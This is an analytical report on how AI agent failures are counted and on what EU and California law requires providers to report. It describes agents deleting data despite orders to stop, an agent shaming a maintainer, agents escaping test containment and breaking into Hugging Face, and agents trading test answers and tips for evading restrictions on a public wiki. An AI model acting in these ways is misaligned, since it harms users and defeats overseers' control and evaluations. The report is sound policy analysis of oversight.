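The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search matched 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 on how strong the evidence was, and 895 scored at least 5. After the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained.

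On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with the human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other, so the scoring is reasonably sound. But 516 of the 698 incidents received the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or fairly minor behaviour. The top score, an 8, went to an agent that published a blog post shaming a software maintainer who had rejected its code. That behaviour is alarming, but the score doesn't measure its cost.

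Most of the harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found was minor or easy to reverse. The clearest financial loss they found was about $270,000 in crypto tokens, which an agent sent to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. They also cite the DataTalks.Club deletion and the Amazon outage involving Kiro as examples of harm, but concede that poor understanding of instructions may explain these incidents better than scheming does.

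The count of 698 is therefore a poor estimate of the number of agent failures. It includes chatbots that lied to their users. The researchers also told the scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, so the count is meant to exclude ordinary errors, which may well cause most of the losses.

### More use, more attention or more failures

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, an increase by a factor of 4.9. More people posting about AI trouble can explain part of the increase but probably not all of it, because posts that passed the first screening rose only by a factor of 1.7, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction by 1.3.

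Greater use could explain much of the rest. Several popular coding agents came out during those five months, and their users can easily copy transcripts from the screen. As a hypothetical example, if agent use also grew by a factor of 4.9, the failure rate would be unchanged, but if use only doubled, the rate would have risen about two and a half times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no figures for use, and accept that their method can't separate these explanations.

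Later counts make the trend harder to interpret. The think tank's project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). June's total was therefore probably well below the 319 found over 32 days in February and March. People are unlikely to have halved their use of agents in the spring, so unless the observatory changed its method, the drop probably had another cause. The models' behaviour may have changed, or people may have posted about fewer incidents.

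By late August 2026, the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents that year. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that software developers had posted most of them, and that the observatory thinks it is missing many others. Office workers who notice an agent's mistake may not be allowed to post the evidence.

News-based databases have different gaps because journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or deadly. The tenth deleted database gets less coverage than the first, even if it costs more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database. Incidents can also enter these databases late. Their data, which ends on 12 March, includes an agent that bulk-deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. What appears to be the same event, dated 23 February, did not enter the AI Incident Database until sometime between May and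 July.

The OECD's chart shows incidents as a share of all AI news, which is the wrong denominator for this purpose. That share has fallen, which could mean that AI is getting safer or that newspapers are writing more about AI company finances. The OECD's entries also vary widely in how many incidents they cover. One entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers the think tank's study of nearly 700 cases, and another, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers the 300 or more incidents of July. The professor's loss of his lecture notes, which he later recovered, also counts as one entry.

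### Scores on the six tests

| Test | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | Loss of Control Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Poor: occasional sums in the text | Poor: a type of harm without an amount | Partial: severity grades, no money | Poor: scores evidence, not cost |
| Bearer | Partial: names those harmed, not what each paid | Poor: broad groups only | Adds nothing to its source | Poor: usually just "the user" |
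| Cause | Partial: broad categories | Poor: explained only in free text | Partial: includes whether the harm was intended | Partial: tries to separate scheming from error |
| Exposure | None | None: compares with news, not use | None | None |
| Coverage | Poor: depends on submissions and editors' research | Poor: depends on the press | Same as its source | Partial: published search rules, unknown reporting fraction |
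| Access | Good: free download of everything | Good for searching | Good: interactive charts | Partial: totals and selected cases |

Like the other databases, AIAAIC only covers events that become public. The AI Incident Database is the best starting point for estimating losses because its free download includes the articles behind each entry. A researcher could read every agent case and record the hours, refunds and payments mentioned. This would give a range of severities for failures that made the news, with scams overrepresented among the exact sums. It wouldn't show how often failures happen, which is also needed to estimate expected losses.

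## Would an agent's failure have to be reported under Article 73 of the EU AI Act?

An agent's failure would usually not have to be reported under Article 73. A legal duty can reach failures that companies keep private and public databases therefore miss. But Article 73 covers only high-risk AI systems, meaning those for a set of sensitive uses and products, and most agents do other work. Reports are also unlikely to be required before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

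### Who reports, and how quickly

Article 73 of the EU AI Act puts the duty to report mainly on providers. A provider must report a serious incident involving its high-risk system to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, in the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or probably did, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. Deaths and some other cases have shorter limits. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

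Deployers will often learn of an incident before the provider does. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, gives a deployer 24 hours to tell the provider. The deployer must also inform the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of the incident, so a failure that nobody notices is never reported.

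Once a provider reports an incident, it has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider can't change the system during its investigation in a way that might affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authority first. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates and changes to log files. Replit announced its fix two days after its customer's post, and a provider under Article 73 might have to notify the authority before making a similar change. Notifying first would slow some repairs a little, but it would preserve evidence that tends to be missing from postmortems.

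### The four harms

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms. The definition has the same wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current law.

| Harm | What the draft guidance adds | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Health harm includes a condition that needs a hospital stay, or a serious psychological illness | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
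| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore | 2 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Damage to property should exceed 5% of its purchase price | 15 days |

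The two-day limit also applies to any serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", meaning roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The duty to report still applies when a person acts between the AI system and the harm. If a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and the bank then refuses the loan, the system has caused the harm indirectly. This helps get agent failures reported, since a company can't avoid reporting just because an employee approved the agent's proposal.

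The draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. Providers of agents could rely on this exclusion often. Amazon, for example, blamed the Kiro outage on an engineer's overly broad permissions. But the draft still requires providers to report incidents caused by "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines to cover ordinary human behaviour and interaction with other AI systems. After so many published cases, a provider would struggle to argue that excessive permissions were unexpected. However, the provider first decides for itself whether the exclusion applies, and an authority may never hear of the cases the provider leaves out.

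The draft treats property damage as serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. It adds that the amount of damage isn't decisive but should "in any case" exceed 5% of the purchase price. Damage of €50,000 would exceed 5% for a machine that cost €500,000, but not for one that cost €2 million. The Commission also wants providers to consider the property's cultural value, the effects on people's livelihoods, and whether the property can be restored. An analyst who received only the reported cases would therefore not know which sizes of loss were missing.

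The 5% rule is much easier to apply to a machine than to a database, because a firm's own records have no purchase price and the draft leaves unclear whether data counts as property. The draft instead covers lost data under irreversible disruption, where its examples include patient data, civil registries and financial transactions that nobody can reliably reconstruct. But losing such records counts there only if it disrupts critical infrastructure, meaning something necessary for an essential service.

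Under the draft, a provider that can't tell within two days whether the damage is permanent still sends an initial report. PocketOS got its data back on the second day after the deletion, so a provider under that deadline might have reported a permanent loss just before the recovery. The reporting form lets the provider close such a case as a "non-reportable incident" and explain why. An authority that kept those closed cases would have useful evidence of how often losses that seem permanent turn out to be recoverable.

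### What goes on the form

The European Commission published a draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), with the guidance.

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Administration | Authority and reference number; dates of the report, incident, detection and awareness; type of report; kind of harm; contact details; reports already made under other laws |
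| AI system | EU database number; name, description and intended purpose; model, catalogue, serial and batch numbers; software and firmware versions |
| Incident | Description of what went wrong, its effects and likely cause; estimated number of users affected; who was operating the system; remedial action; first person to report it |
| Provider's analysis | Preliminary findings; corrective steps; further investigations planned; root causes; whether the risk assessment still holds |
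| General comments | Free text |

None of these fields is for a sum of money. A provider could mention one when describing the effects, but nothing prompts it to. This is odd, because a footnote in the draft guidance recommends considering the "monetary value" of a harm when judging its seriousness. A provider that follows the footnote will already have an estimate.

The form also has no field for the amount of use. Its only measure of scale is the "estimated number of users affected", which may exclude people who were harmed by the system but don't use it. The users of a recruitment system are the recruiters, so if it unfairly rejects 20,000 applicants on behalf of three employers, the number entered could reasonably be three.

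The incident form has fields for serial numbers, batch numbers and firmware versions, which suit physical products. To compare agent failures, an analyst would want to know which AI model the agent ran on, which tools it had and what permissions it held. The form doesn't even have a box to mark the system as an agent. The EU has since created a code for emerging AI technologies that includes "Agentic AI", but it is only used to describe what the bodies that certify AI systems are competent to assess. Adding a similar code to the incident form would take almost no effort and would let authorities find agent cases without reading every description.

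### When the duty starts

Formally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the test for high-risk status and most duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone Article 73, which is outside those sections.

In practice, Article 73 does not yet apply to any system. Only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and the test for whether a system is high-risk now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For systems in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices, it takes effect on 2 August 2028. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates for the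 reporting duty itself.

The provider of a recruitment tool on sale today has no incident to report under Article 73 now and may never have one, even if the tool is already high-risk in substance, whatever the date of the test for that status. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the new rules start, the Act will apply to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Any tool on sale today falls into this group.

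This exemption could last for years. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Agents may lose the exemption sooner than most software, because their providers replace the underlying model so often, if a new model counts as a significant design change. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether it does. Because of the exemption, the first reports in 2028 will come mainly from new or redesigned systems, so a low count that year would be weak evidence about agents in general.

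The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It later planned to develop the guidance during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written in late July, found no final version, and Latvijas Banka's page, which takes account of the Omnibus, still lists a draft. So the 5% floor and the other thresholds could change before anyone has to use them.

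Many member states weren't ready to receive reports anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum listed only five that had notified the Commission of a contact point (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania), and three more whose notifications awaited a final national decision.

The Omnibus also makes some providers report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, instead of to a national authority. This applies when one company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The rule would usually cover a high-risk agent from OpenAI or Anthropic running on the company's own model, while a start-up whose agent ran on the same model would report to a national authority. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and some systems from financial institutions. The Commission could still hold the complete set of data, because national authorities must immediately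 notify it of every serious incident.

### Exemptions for incidents covered by other laws

If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting requirements on the provider of an Annex III system, the provider only has to report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The same limit applies to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. For example, the provider of a diagnostic system would report an injury to a patient under the medical device rules, but would report systematically worse results for one ethnic group under Article 73.

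The exemption sensibly avoids duplicate reporting, but it also excludes much of the most expensive harm. The Commission's draft applies it to AI systems that manage roads, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital infrastructure, because operators in those sectors already report under EU directives on cybersecurity and the resilience of critical services. A blackout caused by such a system would not be reportable under Article 73 even if it ruined a substation, but it would be reportable if the system cut power to poor areas first because it used a proxy for household income.

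The draft has a page on how to decide when a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible, but it exempts the systems most likely to cause one. Its exemption is also broader than the Act's. Under Article 73, the exemption depends on whether the *provider* has an equivalent reporting duty, while the draft exempts whole sectors, where the duty often belongs to the operator. A software company that sells an agent to a water utility might have no such duty. The utility would report the disruption under the law that imposes the duty on it, and its report might never identify the AI system as the cause.

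Article 73 no longer applies directly to machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products with their own rules, and the Commission must add matching reporting requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. The draft guidance predates this change and still treats machinery as covered.

### Four cases

Suppose the postponed rules already apply and each agent is new enough to fall under them.

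| Agent's failure | High-risk use? | Report under Article 73? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes a small firm's database | No | No |
| Recruitment agent rejects applicants by ethnicity at scale | Yes | Yes, within 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| Agent corrupts a civil registry beyond repair | Unclear | Possibly, if the agent is high-risk and no exemption applies |
| Bank's agent makes wrong payments | No | No |

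None of the database deletions at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club would have required a report, and neither would the Amazon outage, because general coding isn't among the high-risk areas in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists those areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. High-risk status depends largely on the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a general coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because one customer is a recruitment firm or because a loss is large.

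Other EU reporting duties might still apply. If the database held personal data, the firm may have to report the loss as a data breach. Since 11 September 2026, the *Cyber Resilience Act* has also required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents. That could cover some attacks on agents, but an agent that misunderstands its task may not have a security problem. Article 55 of the AI Act places a separate reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the AI Act.

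**The recruitment agent** is the clearest case, because the draft uses almost exactly this example. Recruitment is a listed use, and excluding candidates by ethnicity interferes with their rights. It is less certain whether the failure would count as "large scale". A system that rejected thousands of people would surely qualify, but the draft gives no number for deciding whether 40 applicants at one employer would be enough.

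An employer that uses a general-purpose agent to screen CVs gives it a high-risk purpose, and so becomes its provider under the Act. The employer must then report discrimination in its own screening. The original developer must normally help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, but the Omnibus keeps an exception for developers that have clearly specified that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. If the terms of use include such a ban, the employer could have to find the cause of an incident without any right to the developer's help.

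The civil registry failure would have to be reported within two days only if the agent is high-risk and the registry counts as critical infrastructure. The draft names civil registries in its examples of irreversible loss. An agent that decides who receives public benefits is probably high-risk, while one that only files and corrects records may not be.

The directives on cybersecurity and resilience cover central government bodies. If such a body already has to report under those directives, the draft guidance requires it to report only fundamental-rights breaches under Article 73. A national registry that built its own agent could therefore be exempt from reporting the incident the draft uses as an example, though it might still have to report a rights breach if thousands of people were unable to prove their identity or marriage. A private company that supplied the agent, or a town hall,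 might not be exempt. It would help if the final guidance worked through this case from beginning to end.

If an agent that pays a bank's invoices sent €2 million to the wrong recipient, the bank would not have to report it under Article 73, because the article covers high-risk systems and paying invoices is not a high-risk use. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so the bank would have to report a credit agent that turned down applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Even if Article 73 applied to the payment agent, the draft would limit many financial firms to reporting rights breaches, because the EU's law on digital resilience in finance already covers their major technical incidents. It is also doubtful that a misdirected payment is harm to property, since the draft's tests concern repair, replacement and loss of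 use.

### Is a narrow duty a good idea?

In its draft, the Commission argues that the narrow scope keeps authorities from receiving a flow of reports about incidents that need no action or attention from them. This is reasonable, because each report requires an investigation by the provider and sets a seven-day deadline for the authority. At the first section's invented rate of one small loss in 50,000 runs, two billion runs a month would mean 40,000 reports a month. An authority handling that many cases could easily overlook an important one.

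The first stated objective of the Commission's draft is an early warning system that finds harmful patterns, but a pattern often consists of events too small to report one by one. If the same fault costs 5,000 customers €200 each, the total is €1 million, yet no single customer's loss looks serious. The draft's footnote on seriousness mentions "scale and scope", so a provider might be expected to add these losses together, but the draft doesn't explain how or over what period. Near misses are not covered either, whereas related EU directives include events that could have caused a severe disruption.

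The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes more data on the cost of agent failures than the severity threshold does. If the agents in the invented example wrote code and paid invoices, they wouldn't be high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't require a report of any of that month's 41 losses, even with a threshold of one cent.

The flooding argument is a strong objection to 40,000 separate reports but a weak one to a quarterly table of totals by cause and size of loss, which would not need a response within seven days. The Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from their systems' use, and their plans for this monitoring could include such a table. The Commission must publish guidance on the plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template could have fields for losses and task runs, although the plans would still cover only high-risk systems.

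### Scores on the six tests

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Poor | No field for money, and a count of users that may leave out the people harmed |
| Bearer | Poor | The form identifies the provider and the submitter, but not who paid |
| Cause | Good for the cases it covers | The provider must investigate and preserve evidence, though it writes up the cause as free text |
| Exposure | None | No field for runs, hours or number of customers |
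| Coverage | Poor | The rules are public, but most agents fall outside them and nobody knows what share of qualifying incidents providers will report |
| Access | Poor | Reports go to authorities, with no duty in Article 73 to publish them or their totals |

The score for cause depends on providers being frank with an authority that can order corrective measures. Under the form's disclaimer, submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. This may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it isn't a safe harbour (a legal promise not to use the report against the company).

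Providers also have some control over which systems are covered, because a provider in a listed area can conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. It must document that assessment and register the system, which gives authorities a list to check. Outsiders would have less information. The AI Office must publish its decisions, including the company's name, when it finds a company in breach or accepts binding commitments from it. An incident that the provider reported properly and then fixed might lead to no such decision, so outsiders could find it harder to learn about failures that were handled well.

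## What has the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models produced?

The duty has so far produced one report that nobody disputes and probably a second, both from OpenAI. The public cannot read either one. The duty, set out in Article 55 of the AI Act, already applies, while the first Article 73 reports are at least a year away. Article 55 covers the models that agents run on, so it could in principle cover the coding agents that Article 73 leaves out. But only the company that made the model has to report, and only if the harm is serious.

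### Who reports, and what

The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In practice, this covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. A start-up that builds an agent on one of these models normally has no duty under Article 55.

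These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have two more years. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. A breach can now cost a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

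The Act does not specify how many days count as "undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, does set deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the deadlines in Commitment 9 of the Code.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
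| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so the five-day category is an addition. It is useful because many of the known agent incidents are break-ins. After the first report, the provider sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records for at least five years.

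The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The first report covers seven items:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and the victim or affected group
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
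- what the provider has done or will do about it
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The provider can later add a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It can also add any related pattern it found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses.

None of the nine items is a sum of money or a number of people. If PocketOS's deletion had been reportable, "a software company and its car rental customers" would have been a sufficient answer to the item on victims, whether there were 50 rental firms or 500. act legal also suggests the template should have had a clear field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. Without one, anybody counting reports could badly overcount incidents, since a single incident that takes three months to resolve can generate five reports.

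The near-miss item is the part of this duty that comes closest to collecting data on frequency. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that three other parts of the Code require signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks or review their safety plans. But a near miss goes into a report only if it seems connected to a serious incident, so a provider with many near misses and no serious incident would have nothing to report.

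### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion. On 31 July 2026, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of incidents "before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The official gave no dates, so outsiders can't check whether either company met the five-day deadline. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's message was a formal report.

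The other filing concerns DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for about two months in the spring of 2026. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reports that they left about 18,000 messages, swapping answers to test questions and tips for getting past their restrictions. Reuters reported on 4 September that two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent behaviour. OpenAI confirmed it the next day. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to Satter.

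On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had sent a report about the website, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. He did not say when the report arrived. OpenAI may have told its regulator before 4 September, while it was keeping the incident from the public, or only over that weekend, after outsiders had published the evidence.

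OpenAI probably did report the wiki incident, since Reuters quite specifically attributes that account to Regnier. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack but not the wiki. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report when he was asked about the wiki. The Commission hasn't published a report on either incident, so outsiders can't settle the question.

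OpenAI filed no formal report on another episode, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. Independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

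The Commission has since had to ask for information that a working reporting system would already have given it. It sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, citing Euronews). By late November, its questions included how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

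### Did OpenAI have to report?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents while a developer is testing a model. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper for the think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), that the intrusion probably fell outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was still testing the unreleased model internally when it broke out. Article 55(1)(c) binds providers of models that are on the market. Küsters concludes that developers have no clear channel for reporting such an incident to the AI Office.

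Bastians and Herbosch, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, hold instead that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable, but they too think future incidents may not be. OpenAI's agents ran on more than one model, which would support both claims. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, has been released and is available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not cover a test of Sol after its release. This argument would not apply to an escape that involved only unreleased models.

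Küsters omits Sol, which is a serious gap. But the argument from Sol has weak points too. It works only if Sol was on sale in Europe before the July test and contributed to the break-in. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released. That may not matter much, because under the Act an incident can lead to harm "directly or indirectly". OpenAI could also argue that a test copy with reduced safeguards was a different model from the one it sold.

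On unreleased models, the text of the Act supports Küsters even more than his own argument suggests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer whose only model was still in research or development would therefore fall outside Article 55 even without Article 2(8).

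Four passages in the Act pull the other way:

- **Real-world testing.** Article 2(8) doesn't exempt tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test, according to MLex (2026). The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which sounds like something a company does on purpose. OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained, so this is a weak basis for a duty to report.
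- **Recital 115.** The Act's preamble calls for a report if "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. The word "development" suggests that the drafters had accidents before release in mind. A recital helps a court interpret an article but can't override it.
- **Recital 97.** Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 gives this some support. It frees purely internal models from the Act's duties only if they are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that breaks into strangers' accounts may well affect their rights.
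- **The wording of Article 55 itself.** OpenAI is already a bound provider because of the models it sells, and Article 55(1)(c) refers to "serious incidents" without limiting them to those models.

The wording of Article 55 is probably the best argument for a duty to report, at least for a company that already sells such models. A court could still hold that Article 2(8) excludes the whole test, including its consequences, from the Act. The Commission could reduce the doubt by issuing guidance, as Küsters suggests. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends going further by requiring reports on near misses and on incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

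Even if the Act applies, the incident has to be serious. The Hugging Face intrusion easily fits the Code's five-day category. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents stole no customer data, which makes the intrusion harder to fit into the Act's list of harms. The wiki incident is even harder to fit. Hennis goes through the Act's definition and finds that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no known account describes a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Removing 18,000 messages takes somebody's time, but that is hardly a serious harm.

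OpenAI may therefore have reported the wiki incident without having to. The Code reduces the risk of doing so, because signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Voluntary reports beyond the legal minimum help people learn from incidents, but they make incident counts harder to interpret, because the counts then depend on each company's caution as well as its failures.

### The model maker is far from the loss

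The dispute about testing has limited relevance to costs, because most customers who lose money to an agent are using a released model. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, so no exemption for testing would have applied. But deleting a small firm's database would still be unlikely to count as a serious incident.

If the incident did count, Anthropic would have had to report it, but Cursor and PocketOS stood between Anthropic and the rental firms whose Saturday business was disrupted. Under the Code, a provider reports to the best of its knowledge, so Anthropic could have described the model's outputs in detail and the loss only as "several businesses affected". The developer of a model that anyone can download may not learn that an incident happened at all.

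Providers can count the calls to the models they host and the volume of text processed, which are the measures of exposure that Trout and colleagues prefer. The nine items don't include any measure of use. Adding total calls for the period of the incident would take providers very little effort, but they would also need to report the same figure for months without incidents before anyone could calculate a rate.

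Providers also overlook some incidents. OpenAI's agents turned an internal software tool into a shared message board, and Küsters writes that an unrelated outage revealed this about two months later. The messages on DSEwiki were public, and Hennis points out that the Code lists public forums among the places a provider may monitor, but outsiders published the evidence.

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
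| Loss | Poor | The provider describes the harm but need not price it or count the people affected |
| Bearer | Partial | The report identifies a victim or group, not who paid in the end |
| Cause | Good on paper | The provider must trace the chain of events and analyse the root cause, but nobody independent has to check its account |
| Exposure | None | No measure of use, although model makers hold one |
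| Coverage | Poor | Lawyers dispute whether testing counts, few customer losses are serious enough, and providers miss some incidents |
| Access | None | The Commission has published neither the reports nor their dates |

In the first section's hypothetical month, providers would report none of the 40 losses of $5,000. They might report the $2 million loss if the AI Office considered it serious harm to property, but they would not have to state the amount.

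## What must be reported in the United States?

Companies in the United States have to report very few agent failures. No federal law clearly requires them to, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly concerns deaths, injuries and disasters. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The three states define an incident in essentially the same way, and Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met that definition. Most deleted databases and mistaken payments are even further from meeting it.

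### What counts as an incident in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Event | Condition for a report |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results |
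| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

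- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Even a very large loss might therefore not count if it came from an ordinary mistake. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and wipes records worth $2 billion to a bank. The agent has not helped with a weapon or stolen anything, and it is debatable whether it has evaded anyone's control.

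The $1 billion threshold is also far above any loss in the published cases, and more than 500 times the large loss in the first section's invented example. The damage has to come from a single incident, so small losses never add up to a reportable one. At the example's long-run cost of $0.14 a run, agents performing two billion runs a month would lose $1 billion in under four months without anyone having to file a report.

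Under SB 53, a developer has to report any bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model, even a broken finger, whereas Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers injuries only if they seriously harm someone's health. But SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that a robot that hit someone was merely faulty.

SB 53 counts damage to intangible property, so deleted data could qualify, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't. The EU's draft guidance leaves unclear whether deleted data counts. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines an incident slightly more broadly, including theft of model weights that damages property but hurts nobody. That definition only helps decide which employees the chapter protects, so it doesn't lead to more incident reports.

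### What the developer sends, and who can read it

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

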